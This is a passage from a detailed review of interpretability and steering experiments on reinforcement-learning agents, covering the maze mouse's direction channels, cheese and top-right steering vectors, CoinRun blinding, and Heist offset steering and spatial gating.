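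Betley also found that the farther the cheese is from the top-right corner, the less often channel 121 indicates the path to it. The same distance was the best single predictor of the mouse's behavior in Mini and colleagues' regressions. So the preference for cheese near the corner seems to be largely in place before the dense layers, in whatever activates the direction channels. This also helps explain why the mouse is so hard to steer to the bottom right. A false cheese signal there has to pass through layers that often produce the direction of the corner even when the cheese is real.

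### Switching off "go up"

So far this is only a correlation, and channel 121 might not help cause the mouse to go up. Betley tested whether it does by setting the whole channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse starts in the bottom left and should seldom need to go up, so he expected that removing an often misleading push upward would help it find the cheese. He chose 15×15 mazes because the mouse almost never reaches cheese in that corner of the largest ones.

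The unedited mouse found the cheese in 40 percent of the mazes, and the edited mouse found it in 52 percent. Only the edited mouse succeeded in 15.7 percent of the mazes, and only the unedited one in 3.5 percent. (The published percentages for the four possible outcomes add up to 98, which hardly affects the comparison.) The mouse draws its moves at random from the network's probabilities, so two runs in the same maze can end differently by luck. But luck alone would produce about as many losses as gains, and the gains were more than four times as common.

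Betley concludes that high values in channel 121 make the mouse go up. The experiment clearly shows that the channel affects where the mouse ends up, and the result matched his prediction. The evidence about direction is slightly less direct, because he counted arrivals at the cheese rather than upward moves. Zeroing channel 73 in the same mazes would have been a good comparison, since the cheese lay to the right and removing a push in that direction should have made the mouse reach it less often.

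The edit helped because Betley chose mazes in which going up is usually a mistake, so it is not a general fix for goal misgeneralization. In a maze with cheese at the top, the same edit would remove a useful signal. In 42 percent of the test mazes, the mouse missed the cheese both with and without channel 121.

### Many small pushes

Betley's hypothesis is that the whole network contains many separate components, including channel 121, that respond to different features of the input. Each component pushes for a particular move when it is active. Some pushes lead to the cheese and others to the top-right corner, and the same component may do either, depending on the maze. The last layers combine all the pushes, and the mouse goes to the cheese if the combined push towards it is stronger, or to the corner otherwise.

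On this view, the network need not decide between the two destinations in any one place. Explaining why it misgeneralizes then means explaining why the components become active for the path to the corner. Betley's "wild guess" is that the mouse may have learned to go to the top right early in training, and only later to go to the cheese. Training would have ended once it found the cheese every time, before the older tendency had completely disappeared.

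Some of his other results are consistent with this. He lists ten channels in the last convolutional layer that seem to represent directions, including two for up, two for down and several for a pair of directions, such as "down or left". He worked out most of these meanings from the eight rotated pictures and checked only channels 121 and 73 in random mazes.

Betley also zeroed 16 important channels at once in one of his original mazes. This changed the action probabilities a great deal, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese, which suggests that the information is spread over more channels. He admits this was a poor test, because zero is not a neutral value for every channel. One of them normally ranges from about 20 to 55, so setting it to zero creates an off-distribution activation instead of simply removing a signal.

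One commenter remarked that Betley's hypothesis is essentially shard theory. Betley agreed, though he hadn't been thinking of the theory when he wrote the post, which makes the resemblance a little more interesting. But the main evidence is still a detailed study of two channels and a causal test of one.

### Does the network search?

Searching here means considering several possible routes, comparing where they lead, and choosing one. Betley's components do not do this. A strong signal in channel 121 favors going up now, and his experiments show no sign that it encodes later moves. If the network makes its final choice by weighing signals for different directions against each other, the last layers select a move without comparing routes. Steering the mouse by editing channel 55 doesn't require a search either, because a false cheese signal could change which direction channels become active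 around the mouse.

But the pushes can't come from a simple rule such as "go up when the cheese is above you". In Betley's original pair of mazes, changing one wall changed the signal from up to right. The network must therefore take account of how the corridors connect before the last convolutional layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) reports similar behavior in one of the maze networks. When the mouse could go up or left, and left brought it closer to its goal, the network gave left a probability of 96 percent, despite the mouse's general tendency to move up and right.

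Trim and Grayston also looked for signs of how the network computes its route. They treated the activations at each position in a layer as a vector with one entry per channel, clustered similar vectors, and colored each position by its cluster. In the first layer, the clusters corresponded to simple features such as corners, straight paths, the cheese and the mouse. In the second, the region associated with the mouse had expanded along the corridors. One kind of activation seemed to spread along the path to the mouse's right and another along the path above it.

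They suggest that this may be the beginning of a flood fill, in which a label spreads from one square to the open squares next to it, then to their open neighbors, until it has reached every connected square. If the label records the mouse's first move, whichever label reaches the cheese gives the right way to go. Convolutions are well suited to this because each one can spread a label by one position.

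Whether this counts as search depends partly on the definition. A flood fill explores alternative routes all at once and finds the correct first move, but it doesn't have to represent a route as a sequence of moves or compare plans.

The evidence for a flood fill is weak. Trim and Grayston describe the patterns as fuzzy, say that they don't fully understand this layer, and did not change any activations to see whether the spreading labels affect the mouse's moves. A flood fill would also have limited reach, because the network has only 15 convolutions and even on its coarsest grid a position spans about three squares. A label could cross a large maze in a straight line, but it might not reach the end of a path that doubles back many times.

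The network might also simplify the maze while processing it. Trim and Grayston found the clusters much harder to interpret in the layer that contains channel 55, and one explanation they consider is that the network has discarded useless details such as short dead ends. Finding the way requires much less exploration once the dead ends are gone. They did not test this idea.

The regular layout of the mazes may make simple methods more effective. Betley noticed that if you number the rows and columns from zero, the maze generator always makes squares with two even coordinates open and squares with two odd coordinates walls. The mouse therefore has a real choice of direction only on the even squares, and a few known walls often determine what is next to them. Betley wonders whether a network trained on less regular mazes would have a clear "go up" channel.

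There is stronger evidence of planning in other networks. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) describes a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The network extends planned paths internally and cuts them back when they run into obstacles. Nobody has found anything like this in the maze network.

A commenter on the first write-up by Mini and colleagues suggested a way to find where any planning begins. Hiding the cheese should work at any layer that is still decoding the picture, so the layer where it stops working would be where the network has started to plan. The same reasoning applies to giving the network a false cheese location. Editing the location works at the layer with channel 55, and Betley found channels that represent directions in a layer seven convolutions later. An obvious next experiment is to edit channel 55, record channel 121 and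 the layers in between, and see where the false location turns into a direction.

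## Adding and subtracting the difference between two forward passes

Before anyone noticed channel 55, Mini and colleagues tried a cruder way to influence the mouse that required no knowledge of individual channels. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and took the difference between the activations from the two runs. When they subtracted this difference from the activations in later forward passes, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. A pattern of activations used this way is called a steering vector, and researchers have since used many of them in language models.

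### The cheese vector

Let A(x) stand for the 32,768 activations in the layer that contains channel 55 when the mouse is at square x, and A₀(x) for the activations when the cheese is missing but everything else is the same. If s is the mouse's starting square, the cheese vector is

V = A(s) − A₀(s)

At every step, the edit replaces the layer's activations with

A′(x) = A(x) + αV

and the network completes the forward pass from there. Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector, and setting it to +1 adds it. The researchers compute V once for each maze and keep it fixed while the mouse moves.

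They illustrate the calculation with an imaginary network that has only two activations in this layer. With the mouse at the start, the activations are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without it, so V is (1, 1). Suppose the mouse later reaches the top-right corner, where the activations with cheese in the maze are (0, 0). Subtracting V gives (−1, −1), and the network computes its next move from these numbers.

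At the starting square, the subtraction has exactly the same effect as removing the cheese, because (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2). Nothing guarantees this at other squares. If the activations in the top-right corner without cheese were (0, −2), the edited values of (−1, −1) would be wrong for a maze with cheese and for one without. The edit matches a cheese-free maze at square x only if

A(x) − A₀(x) = A(s) − A₀(s)

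which means that the cheese makes the same difference to the layer wherever the mouse is.

The network's design makes this condition easier to meet. At this layer, the cheese and the mouse can each affect only a patch about ten positions wide in each channel. Where the two patches don't overlap, the mouse's position can't change the cheese's contribution. Subtracting V is therefore exactly equivalent to removing the cheese from the picture if the mouse is more than roughly 17 squares from the cheese along the rows or columns, both at the start and now. At shorter distances, where the mouse makes most of its decisions, the two can differ.

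### Subtracting it works, adding it does not

The researchers subtracted the vector at the decision squares of 100 mazes, which lowered the median probability of moving towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03. Most of the lost probability went to moving towards the top-right corner. The probability of moving towards the cheese rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005.

Subtracting the cheese vector has a much stronger effect than switching off a single channel. When Peli Grietzer set channel 55 to zero in dozens of mazes, the mouse pursued the cheese only slightly less. The cheese vector covers all 128 channels, so subtracting it also removes copies of the cheese's position that nobody has identified.

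Any large disturbance might distract the mouse from the cheese, so the researchers also tried adding random numbers about as large as the entries of V. In their published example, this made the mouse's moves incoherent. The mouse could still find its way to the top right when they subtracted the cheese vector instead.

Adding the vector had almost no effect on the probability of turning towards the cheese. The researchers tried other values of α, but these made little difference.

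### Hiding the cheese at one place

The researchers found that a vector from one maze generally works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. The vector from one of their mazes did nothing in a second maze with cheese somewhere else, but it worked in a third, which had different walls and cheese at the same place in the picture. They based this finding on individual examples and did not publish a success rate. It conflicts with their first guess, that the vector represented a general motivation to seek cheese. If it did, adding it should have made the mouse pursue cheese more, and a vector from one maze should have worked in any other.

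Grietzer proposed that subtracting the vector hides cheese at one place in the picture. Adding it would then only strengthen the signal for cheese that the network already detects.

Typical values in channel 55 show how this could work. The channel is at about 0.6 where the cheese is and −0.2 elsewhere, so V should contain roughly 0.8 at the cheese's position. Subtracting it brings the activation back to −0.2, as if there were no cheese. In a maze with cheese somewhere else, the same subtraction leaves the real signal at 0.6 and lowers an irrelevant position from −0.2 to −1.0. The next residual block begins by setting negative values to zero, so it treats −1.0 and −0.2 alike. (Negative values can still reach later layers by the path that bypasses the block.)

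Adding the vector would raise the activation from 0.6 to about 1.4. Grietzer's explanation requires the later layers to respond to 1.4 much as they do to 0.6. But in the single-activation edit, a value of 5.5 attracted the mouse more effectively than 0.6, so the response to this channel does not simply level off at 0.6. The two cases are not fully comparable, because the single-activation edit must create a target without support from the other channels. Still, the failure of addition is weaker evidence for Grietzer's proposal than the pattern of transfer.

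A more direct test compares the edited network in a maze with cheese to the unedited network in the same maze without cheese. The action probabilities were practically identical at every square in two of the mazes that Mini and colleagues show, but not in a third. The researchers conclude that hiding the cheese is an important but incomplete approximation to what the vector does.

The third maze is only 5×5 squares, so the mouse is always close to the cheese, and the patches that the two affect always overlap. The subtraction should therefore be least exact in this maze. In large mazes, the way convolutions work partly guarantees the match. The results support the idea that the edit hides the cheese, but they are not evidence that it affects anything like a motive.

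The results at other layers don't fit this explanation so well. In a follow-up post on these vectors, Turner says he subtracted the cheese vector at every available layer and kept the one that looked interesting. He later recalled that no other layer had given good results, though he hadn't rechecked. But the cheese and the mouse affect smaller patches in earlier layers, so subtraction there should match hiding the cheese even more closely. Inside a residual block, information about the cheese can bypass the edited layer, which might explain some of the failures. It would not explain a failure at the end of an earlier block, where the bypass has already rejoined the main path.

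Subtracting the cheese vector also works in networks other than network 5. Before trying the 14 others that Langosco and colleagues had trained, Turner gave an 80 percent probability that subtraction would visibly work in at least seven. He judged that it worked in 13, although network 2 pursues cheese so rarely that its result is ambiguous. Network 1 already ignores the cheese, so the edit has nothing to remove. In network 6, adding the vector did increase pursuit of the cheese in the maze that Turner shows. Addition may therefore fail only in particular networks, and not for cheese vectors in general.

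### An earlier way to blind an agent

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues partly blinded an agent to particular objects in an earlier study, *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). Their agent played a version of CoinRun in which it had to avoid buzzsaws and moving enemies on its way to the coin. Like the maze network, it had no memory.

They first estimated how much each activation in the third of the network's five convolutional layers contributed to the critic's prediction of success. They then used an automated factorization to reduce these contributions to a few combinations of channels, which they matched by eye to types of object. Each combination is a direction v, a list of 32 numbers, one for each channel in the layer.

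To blind the agent to an object, they removed the part of the activations that lies along v. If a is the list of activations at one position, the next layer receives

a − v(v · a) / (v · v)

For example, if v is (1, 0) and a is (3, 2), the result is (0, 2). The researchers built this calculation into the next layer's weights, so the change is permanent, unlike the cheese vector. It also applies at every position in the image, whereas the cheese vector hides cheese only near one place. Each direction they found was close to a single channel, so the edit had nearly the same effect as disconnecting that channel.

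They tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused its failures.

| Version | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Unedited, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

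The edits were well targeted. Blinding the agent to buzzsaws made it about 34 times as likely to fail at one, without making it worse at avoiding enemies. Blinding it to enemies moving left also caused more collisions with enemies moving right, probably because enemies can turn around.

The edit produced only about 39 percent of the increase in failures that complete blindness to buzzsaws would cause (last row). Repeating the procedure raised this to around 50 percent at most before it damaged the agent's other abilities. Hilton and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws, much as the maze network has ways of detecting cheese beyond the eleven channels.

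### Blindness and indifference

An agent that is blind to an object lacks information about it, while an indifferent agent has the information but is neither attracted to the object nor repelled by it. In CoinRun, the edited agent still completed most levels but ran into buzzsaws far more often. Blindness explains this more naturally than indifference. The only reward is for the coin, and buzzsaws matter because they stop the agent from reaching it, so an agent that still pursued the coin and could detect a buzzsaw in its path would probably jump.

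The maze is harder to interpret because the cheese is a possible target. The mouse would walk past the cheese if it couldn't detect it, but also if it detected it and had no tendency to approach it.

Telling the two apart would require another use for the cheese's location. In the bakery example, a woman who has given up bread can still direct a stranger to the shop next to the bakery, but a woman who doesn't know the bakery exists can't. For the mouse, researchers could subtract the cheese vector and check whether a probe can still read the cheese's position from later layers. If it can't, the edit has blinded the network to the cheese. If it can, the network may still have the information without acting on it. The researchers did not report such a test, but subtracting the vector had nearly the same effect as removing the cheese, which makes blindness more likely.

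### The top-right vector

Subtracting the cheese vector removes an attraction, and Turner wanted to know whether another vector could create one. He had failed to find such a vector in January 2023. He gave his next idea a 30 percent chance of working on the first attempt, and it worked.

The idea came from an observation of Grietzer's. The mouse tends to go to the top right more strongly when the open squares there extend closer to the actual corner. In some mazes they stop short of it, and the mouse may settle well below the top-right region. Turner took such a maze, m, and made a copy, m′, with an added corridor to the corner. He left the cheese where it was and put the mouse at the start in both. The top-right vector is

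T = A(m′) − A(m)

where A now stands for the activations in each maze with the mouse at the start. (The formula in the main text of the paper by Mini and colleagues has a different order and omits the cheese from one maze, but their appendix agrees with Turner's version.) The corridor matters, because Turner found that an isolated open square in the corner was not enough.

In 100 mazes, adding T increased the probability of moving towards the top right at the decision square, but subtracting it did not reduce that probability. The cheese vector, by contrast, works when subtracted but not when added.

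The strength of the edit mattered less than one might expect. In one maze, adding half the vector had a minor effect, and adding the full vector drew the mouse strongly to the top right. Adding five or ten times the vector left the policy mostly coherent, but adding twenty times the vector made the mouse much more likely to move down or left. The vector often had less effect in small mazes, and in one it had none.

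### A corridor that is not there

Mini and colleagues suggest that the policy tracks how high a priority it is to go to the top-right corner, and that adding T raises this priority. A reader of Turner's post proposed instead that the vector makes the network respond as if the maze had an open path to the corner.

The arithmetic supports the reader's explanation, at least near the start. When the mouse is at its starting square, A(m) + T equals A(m′). The later layers receive the same numbers as they would from a picture of the maze with the corridor, so they must produce the same action probabilities. This explains what happens there without any change in the network's priorities.

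The explanation also accounts for why subtraction fails, since removing a corridor from a maze that doesn't have one should change little. The same reasoning explains why the cheese vector works when subtracted but not when added. Subtracting it removes cheese that is there, while adding it marks a place where the network already detects cheese.

If T represented a priority, subtracting T should lower that priority, although the later layers might respond to increases and not to decreases. A good test would be to subtract a top-right vector computed in one maze from a run in another maze that already has a path to the corner. If the vector represents a corridor, the mouse should become less attracted to the corner.

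Turner thinks it is reasonable to say the edited network wants the corner more, but by "wants X" he means "contextually influences the policy to steer towards X". A false signal of an open corridor could satisfy that definition, so the disagreement is partly about what "wants" means.

Top-right vectors also transfer between mazes. When Turner took the vector from one maze and added it in another, the mouse went to the top right. In a third maze, it tended to go up and then right but didn't quite reach the corner. Top-right vectors seem more general than the cheese vector, which works only for cheese near one place. But the top-right corners of large mazes are all near the same place in the picture, so a vector tied to that place would also transfer between them.

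Turner also added a vector from a 3×3 maze to the network's activations in a much larger maze, and the mouse went to the middle. Small mazes sit near the center of the picture, so the top right of a 3×3 maze is close to the middle of a large one. The vector may have drawn the mouse to where the small maze's corner had been. This is only one example, but it is hard to explain if the vector represents a general goal of going to the top right.

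### Using both vectors at once

Turner also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector in the same forward pass:

A′(x) = A(x) − V + T

The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the extreme top right, as if each edit had its usual effect. This surprised the researchers, who had thought the vectors might interfere with each other. But if the cheese is far from the corner, the two vectors mainly change different positions in the layer, so they can't interfere much there.

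The combination is also a fairly easy test, because a mouse that ignores the cheese usually heads for the top right anyway. A harder test would be to hide the real cheese while attracting the mouse to a place it rarely visits. One of the researchers thought subtracting the cheese vector might make it easier to send the mouse to the far corners of large mazes by editing the cheese-tracking channels, but he had not measured this.

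## How a policy with several goals selects the next one

The maze game contains only one object worth reaching, so the maze network never had to choose between objects. Heist, another Procgen game, contains up to four, which the agent must take in a fixed order. A master's student at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, trained a network on Heist to find out how it selects its next target. (The student is probably Ben Sturgeon, whose profile on the funding website Manifund describes a degree under Shock on the interpretability of reinforcement-learning models.) The researchers found that they could change the network's choice by adding the same number to every activation in a layer.

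### The game and the network

A Heist level is a maze with a gem in it. In the hardest levels, the gem lies behind blue, green and red locks, and each lock opens with the key of the same color. The agent has to fetch the blue key, then the green, then the red. Only the gem earns a reward. Some levels have fewer keys, and the simplest have none, so the agent just walks to the gem. The colors of the walls and background vary from level to level.

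PPO can struggle with this game. In *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023), plain PPO scored 29.6, and a method that improves the network's prediction of the next subtask raised the score to 71.0. The Cape Town researchers used plain PPO but trained it on an unlimited supply of generated levels instead of the usual 200 to 500 fixed ones. Their network earned an average reward of 9.99 out of 10 after about 800 million steps. It did not learn the game without this variety of levels.

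The network is a smaller version of the maze network's IMPALA design, with five convolutional layers instead of 15. It follows the network that Hilton and colleagues used for CoinRun in *Understanding RL Vision*. The researchers chose it because it had fewer layers to analyze. Most of their results concern the convolutional layers conv1a, conv2a, conv3a and conv4a, listed in order from the input image. Three dense layers, fc1, fc2 and fc3, follow the convolutional layers.

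### Shared channels

The researchers first put the agent at the foot of a T-shaped maze with an object at the end of one arm and let it walk through once. At each step they made four versions of the picture, identical except for the object, which was the blue key, the green key, the red key or the gem. They ran the network on all four and averaged each channel's activations over its whole grid.

The same channels were active for all four objects, including blue keys and gems, but at different levels. As the agent walked, a channel's average activation rose and fell in nearly the same way whichever object was there. The correlation between these curves averaged 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a. A constant gap between two curves doesn't lower their correlation, so a channel with averages of −3, −2 and −1 for one object and −6, −5 and −4 for another would have a correlation of exactly 1.

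The researchers conclude that the network uses the same mechanism for every object and marks the current one by the level of activation. The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look. The agent's position is the main thing that changes from one step to the next, and it is the same in all four versions of the picture. The curves would therefore move together even in a channel that had little to do with the objects. The constant gaps between the curves are more informative, because only the object can have caused them.

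### Blue first, even without locks

The next maze was shaped like a cross, with one object in each arm and no locks. The researchers varied the objects' positions from trial to trial. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but in 93 percent of trials it took the blue key first.

They originally wanted to study how the agent weighs one target against another, and expected efficiency to matter. Instead, the network strongly prefers the order blue, green, red, gem, whether or not the keys are useful. Training explains this well enough. A blue key always came with a blue lock, so fetching the key was always right, and the reward didn't distinguish "fetch the blue key if there is one" from "fetch whatever you need to reach the gem". The two rules differ only when the locks are missing. This is another case of goal misgeneralization, but a mild one, since the agent can still reach the gem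 after a detour for a useless key.

### Adding one number to a whole layer

If the level of activation determines which object the agent pursues, then shifting the level should change its choice. The researchers tested this in the cross-shaped maze by replacing every activation A in a layer with

A′ = A + c

where c is the same number for every channel and every position. This is called offset steering.

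In conv4a, an offset of +4.8 made the agent take the green key first in 94 percent of trials. Negative offsets favored the red key, which the agent took in 52 percent of trials at −5.8. At the most extreme offsets, the agent more often collected nothing, but it could generally still find its way around. Steering the agent towards or away from an object by the method used for the cheese vector was much less effective.

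In the maze edits, Mini and colleagues specified where the mouse should go by raising one activation in a cheese-tracking channel. The offset instead changed which kind of object the agent went for, without specifying a location. The green key was in different arms in different trials, so the network still had to use the picture to find it.

Offsets also worked in the other convolutional layers, but not in a way that anyone could have predicted:

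- In conv2a, offsets of about 0.3 in either direction were enough. The red key reached 75 percent at +0.30, and the gem 12.2 percent at +0.40.
- In conv1a, the best offset sent the agent to the gem in 50 percent of trials, compared with about 3 percent in conv4a.

The red key therefore needed a negative offset in conv4a and a positive one in conv2a. The researchers call the method somewhat unprincipled, because you have to try many values to learn which object each one selects. Typical activations can be much larger in one layer than in another, so the small offsets in conv2a aren't necessarily gentler edits.

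They suggest that the red key is harder to select than the green one because the agent always collects red last of the three keys in training, and so has the strongest tendency not to go for it first. The gem result fits this explanation, since the agent collects the gem after all the keys and it was the hardest to select in conv4a.

Their explanation for the success with the gem in conv1a is that an edit so early in the network takes effect before the network has combined its information about the objects into a target, and so bypasses the learned order. Another possible explanation is that the edit makes the network mistake one object for another. The keys differ in color, and a constant added to the first layer could distort how later layers register color. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents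 in a simplified version of the maze game and concluded that the agents detected the goal object through just one of the image's three color components. If something similar happens in Heist, an agent that goes to the gem after an edit to conv1a may be taking it for a blue key.

### A record of what is left to do

To find out why the activation level matters, the researchers tracked each channel's average activation through whole episodes of the ordinary game. In the channels that varied most, the average jumped each time the agent collected something. In channel 18 of conv4a, it rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end.

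The jumps come from particular parts of the grid. Early in an episode, strongly negative regions follow the maze's corridors and cover the areas the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects a key, the region around that key changes abruptly from strongly negative to nearly zero. The researchers call this spatial gating. A network without memory needs a mechanism like this because it has to infer how far the game has progressed from each new image.

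Spatial gating would explain why a positive offset makes the agent skip the blue key. Activations are lowest at the start and rise as the agent makes progress, so adding a constant makes them look like those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. The offset is also about the right size. Channel 18 rises by 11.8 over an episode with three keys, or roughly 4 per key, and the best offset for the green key was 4.8. This is only a rough check, since other channels vary less and the rise may differ between keys.

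On this account, the offset gives the network false information about its progress. Suppose the woman from the bakery example always buys bread before going to the post office. If someone persuades her that the bread is already in her bag, she will walk straight to the post office, although she likes bread as much as ever. The agent that goes for the green key may likewise be following its usual order from the wrong step.

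This explanation is incomplete. A negative offset should make the game look as if it had barely begun and so strengthen the preference for blue, but in conv4a it led the agent to the red key. The researchers are unsure why and suggest some wraparound effect. A positive offset also raises the whole grid, whereas collecting a key mainly changes the region around it, so the offset is at best a crude imitation of a later stage.

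### Setting regions to zero

A more direct test of spatial gating is to erase the negative regions. In the cross-shaped maze, the researchers held the activations at zero in three of the four arms and did not change them in the fourth. The maze stayed the same, and the agent could still walk anywhere. In every trial it went to the fourth arm.

They then shuffled the objects among the arms, and the agent still avoided the regions set to zero, whichever objects were in them. Unlike the offset, which acts on kinds of object, this edit acts on places. You therefore have to know where the green key is to steer the agent to it by setting regions to zero.

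The researchers also looked for the smallest set of channels the edit needed. They started with all 32 and removed channels one by one as long as the edit kept working. Editing a set of 13 was enough to repel the agent from any region in every trial. Leaving out one of these could lower the success rate by as much as 25 percent.

Zero is a normal value for these channels, so the experiment avoids the main weakness of the offsets, which push the network into states it never reaches in play. The researchers regard it as their strongest causal evidence. It shows that later layers need these activations to send the agent into an arm, but not that the negative values specifically matter. Setting every channel to zero in three arms removes nearly all the information the later layers could use about what is there, and an agent that can detect only one object will go to it. The result with 13 channels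 is more informative, because the other 19 still carried whatever information they normally carry about the three arms.

The researchers also describe the negative values in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In the first, negative values mark a region as worth visiting, and setting them to zero removes the mark. In the second, they suppress targets that the agent should leave for later, and the suppression lifts as the agent makes progress. The experiment favors the first description, because if negative values only suppressed targets, setting them to zero should have attracted the agent.

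The effect of setting a region to zero depends on what happens to negative values after the edited layer. If the next step sets them all to zero, as in the maze network's residual blocks, then −12 and 0 have the same effect on everything that follows, and the edit can work only by erasing positive values. Setting only the negative values to zero would show whether the agent relies on the negative or the positive ones.

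### Where the network represents its target

The researchers also trained linear probes on each layer to predict which object was the current target and which direction the agent should move in.

| Probe accuracy for | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

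They interpret these figures as showing two stages, in which the convolutional layers identify the target and the dense layers turn it into a direction. This would explain why edits to the convolutional layers can redirect the agent without making it clumsy, since the edits change the target before the dense layers compute a direction.

The target figures support the first half of this claim, since accuracy is nearly perfect from conv2a to conv4a and then declines. The second half is less clear, because the direction is about as easy to read from conv3a as from fc1, and harder to read in between. Betley also found direction signals in the maze network's last convolutional layer, before the dense layers.

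In conv1a, the probe for the target did no better than chance, even though the researchers found individual channels in that layer that detected particular objects with over 90 percent accuracy (five for blue keys, five for red keys and three for the gem). The probe had access to all of those channels, and the remaining keys determine which one comes next. Its failure may therefore have more to do with how it was trained than with what the layer contains. Similarly, the agent's moves depend on fc3, so that layer must carry the direction in some form, even if the probe could not read it.

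High accuracy also doesn't prove that the network represents the agent's current target itself. In ordinary play, the keys still in the maze determine the target, so a probe could succeed by decoding only which keys remain. The offsets provide a way to test this. When an offset sends the agent to the green key while the blue one is still in view, a probe on a later layer should output green if it decodes the target, and blue if it decodes only which keys are present.

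### Do the channels hide separate signals?

A channel that responds to four objects might be mixing four separate signals, one per object. Interpretability researchers call this polysemanticity, and they often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to separate the signals. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and to reconstruct the original activations from that list. If the Heist network had separate signals for the blue key and the gem, the SAE might give each its own feature.

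The researchers trained five SAEs on each of two layers, conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many features as the layer has channels. When they replaced a layer's real activations with the SAE reconstructions, the agent performed at 102 percent of its original level for conv3a and 99.6 percent for conv4a.

The researchers then compared channels with SAE features in a forked maze with one object at the end of each branch. They set a single channel or feature to a chosen value at one position and recorded which object the agent went to. The same channel or feature could redirect the agent to several different objects, depending on the value. The SAEs had not produced a separate feature for each object, and the researchers conclude that sharing channels is a real property of the network.

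That conclusion is plausible, but the SAE's failure to find anything new is weak evidence that there is nothing new to find. The SAE has four times as many features as the layer has channels, so without strong enough pressure to keep most features inactive, it can reconstruct the layer almost perfectly by copying each channel into its own feature. Its features will then behave like the channels. Most of the successful edits in this experiment also used values well above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. The researchers accept that such edits reveal something about the structure of the learned weights, not how the network ordinarily picks a target.

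The probes and SAEs showed which channels respond to which objects, but they did not show that activation levels shift during an episode. Tracking simple averages from the first step to the last revealed this shift.

### Dedicated and shared channels

Mini and colleagues found channels that seemed dedicated to the cheese, whereas the Heist network uses the same channels for all its objects. The Cape Town researchers suggest that networks with one goal may represent goals differently from networks with several.

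The comparison is less direct because the maze game has no second object. If training had included a key or a gem, a cheese-tracking channel might have responded to it just as well, which would make it a channel for whatever is worth reaching. The two networks also differ in size, game and amount of training. The small design alone doesn't force objects to share channels, since single channels in the CoinRun network came close to representing buzzsaws or enemies. But the Heist network may represent keys on a common scale because its agent has to pursue them one at a time, whereas a CoinRun agent has to avoid buzzsaws and enemies whenever they appear.

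The Heist results come from one game and one small network, and mostly from one of the 60 checkpoints saved during training. Spatial gating also appeared at other checkpoints, but the roles of individual channels drifted, so the set of 13 channels may not work at another point in training.

Other work suggests that a second training run could differ even more. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that retraining an agent with only a different random seed could change which objects it preferred. *MultiSTEVE-1s* (2026) provides a collection of similarly trained agents that follow instructions in Minecraft. They are about equally good at familiar tasks, but in one unfamiliar setting, one agent killed villagers less than 5 percent of the time and another nearly 50 percent. Flipping a single bit produced agents that differed almost as much as agents trained with entirely different random choices. Several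 attention heads, components that select what information to use, kept their roles across these agents, but how strongly they attended to the same important frame varied a lot. Similarly, the general mechanism lasts across the Heist network's checkpoints while the details change. The preference for the blue key would probably survive retraining, because the game enforces that order, but the effect of a particular offset might not.

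### Selecting goals in other games

An attempt to change goals in a more open-ended game had less success. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, which also appeared as *Searching for Goals* on Thomas Bush's website, describes an agent that gathers materials, crafts items and earns rewards for a range of achievements. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the next achievement the agent would complete, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. They hoped to use the probes' learned directions as steering vectors, so that adding the vector for a different item would make the agent pursue it. They found only reflexes tied to particular goals, which they could partly redirect, and no general goal-directed reasoning that they could redirect this way.

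The Heist agent may also be following something like a reflex when it goes for the blue key even though no lock requires it. It may be easy to redirect because the order of the keys is fixed. Heist has only four objects and one sequence, so false information about progress is enough to change the agent's next target. A game where the agent can pursue many achievements in many orders has no single scale of progress from start to end.

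Agents with memory could select targets in yet another way, by storing a choice and keeping to it. Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, traced the memory of such an agent to small circuits and used them to edit its behavior, with an average success rate of 90 percent. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied agents that forage for food in a large simulated landscape. The agents remembered several properties of each food patch and showed signs of planning future visits. As in Heist, the researchers had to analyze behavior over long periods to see this, and they used methods from neuroscience. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, where several boxes have to end up on several targets. When two boxes are headed for the same target, the network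 assigns one of them to another target while it is still planning.

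## Policies that plan: changing the route and changing the goal

Networks trained to play Sokoban represent a sequence of future moves, and researchers have changed that sequence while the agent was playing. Nobody has shown that the maze network or the Heist network represents such a sequence. The Sokoban experiments help to distinguish edits that change only the agent's route from edits that change its destination.

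### A puzzle that punishes haste

In Sokoban, an agent must push four boxes onto four marked squares, called targets, in a small walled grid. Any box can go on any target. The agent pushes a box by walking into it and cannot pull one, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, and earns 10 for finishing the level. It also loses 0.1 points for each step.

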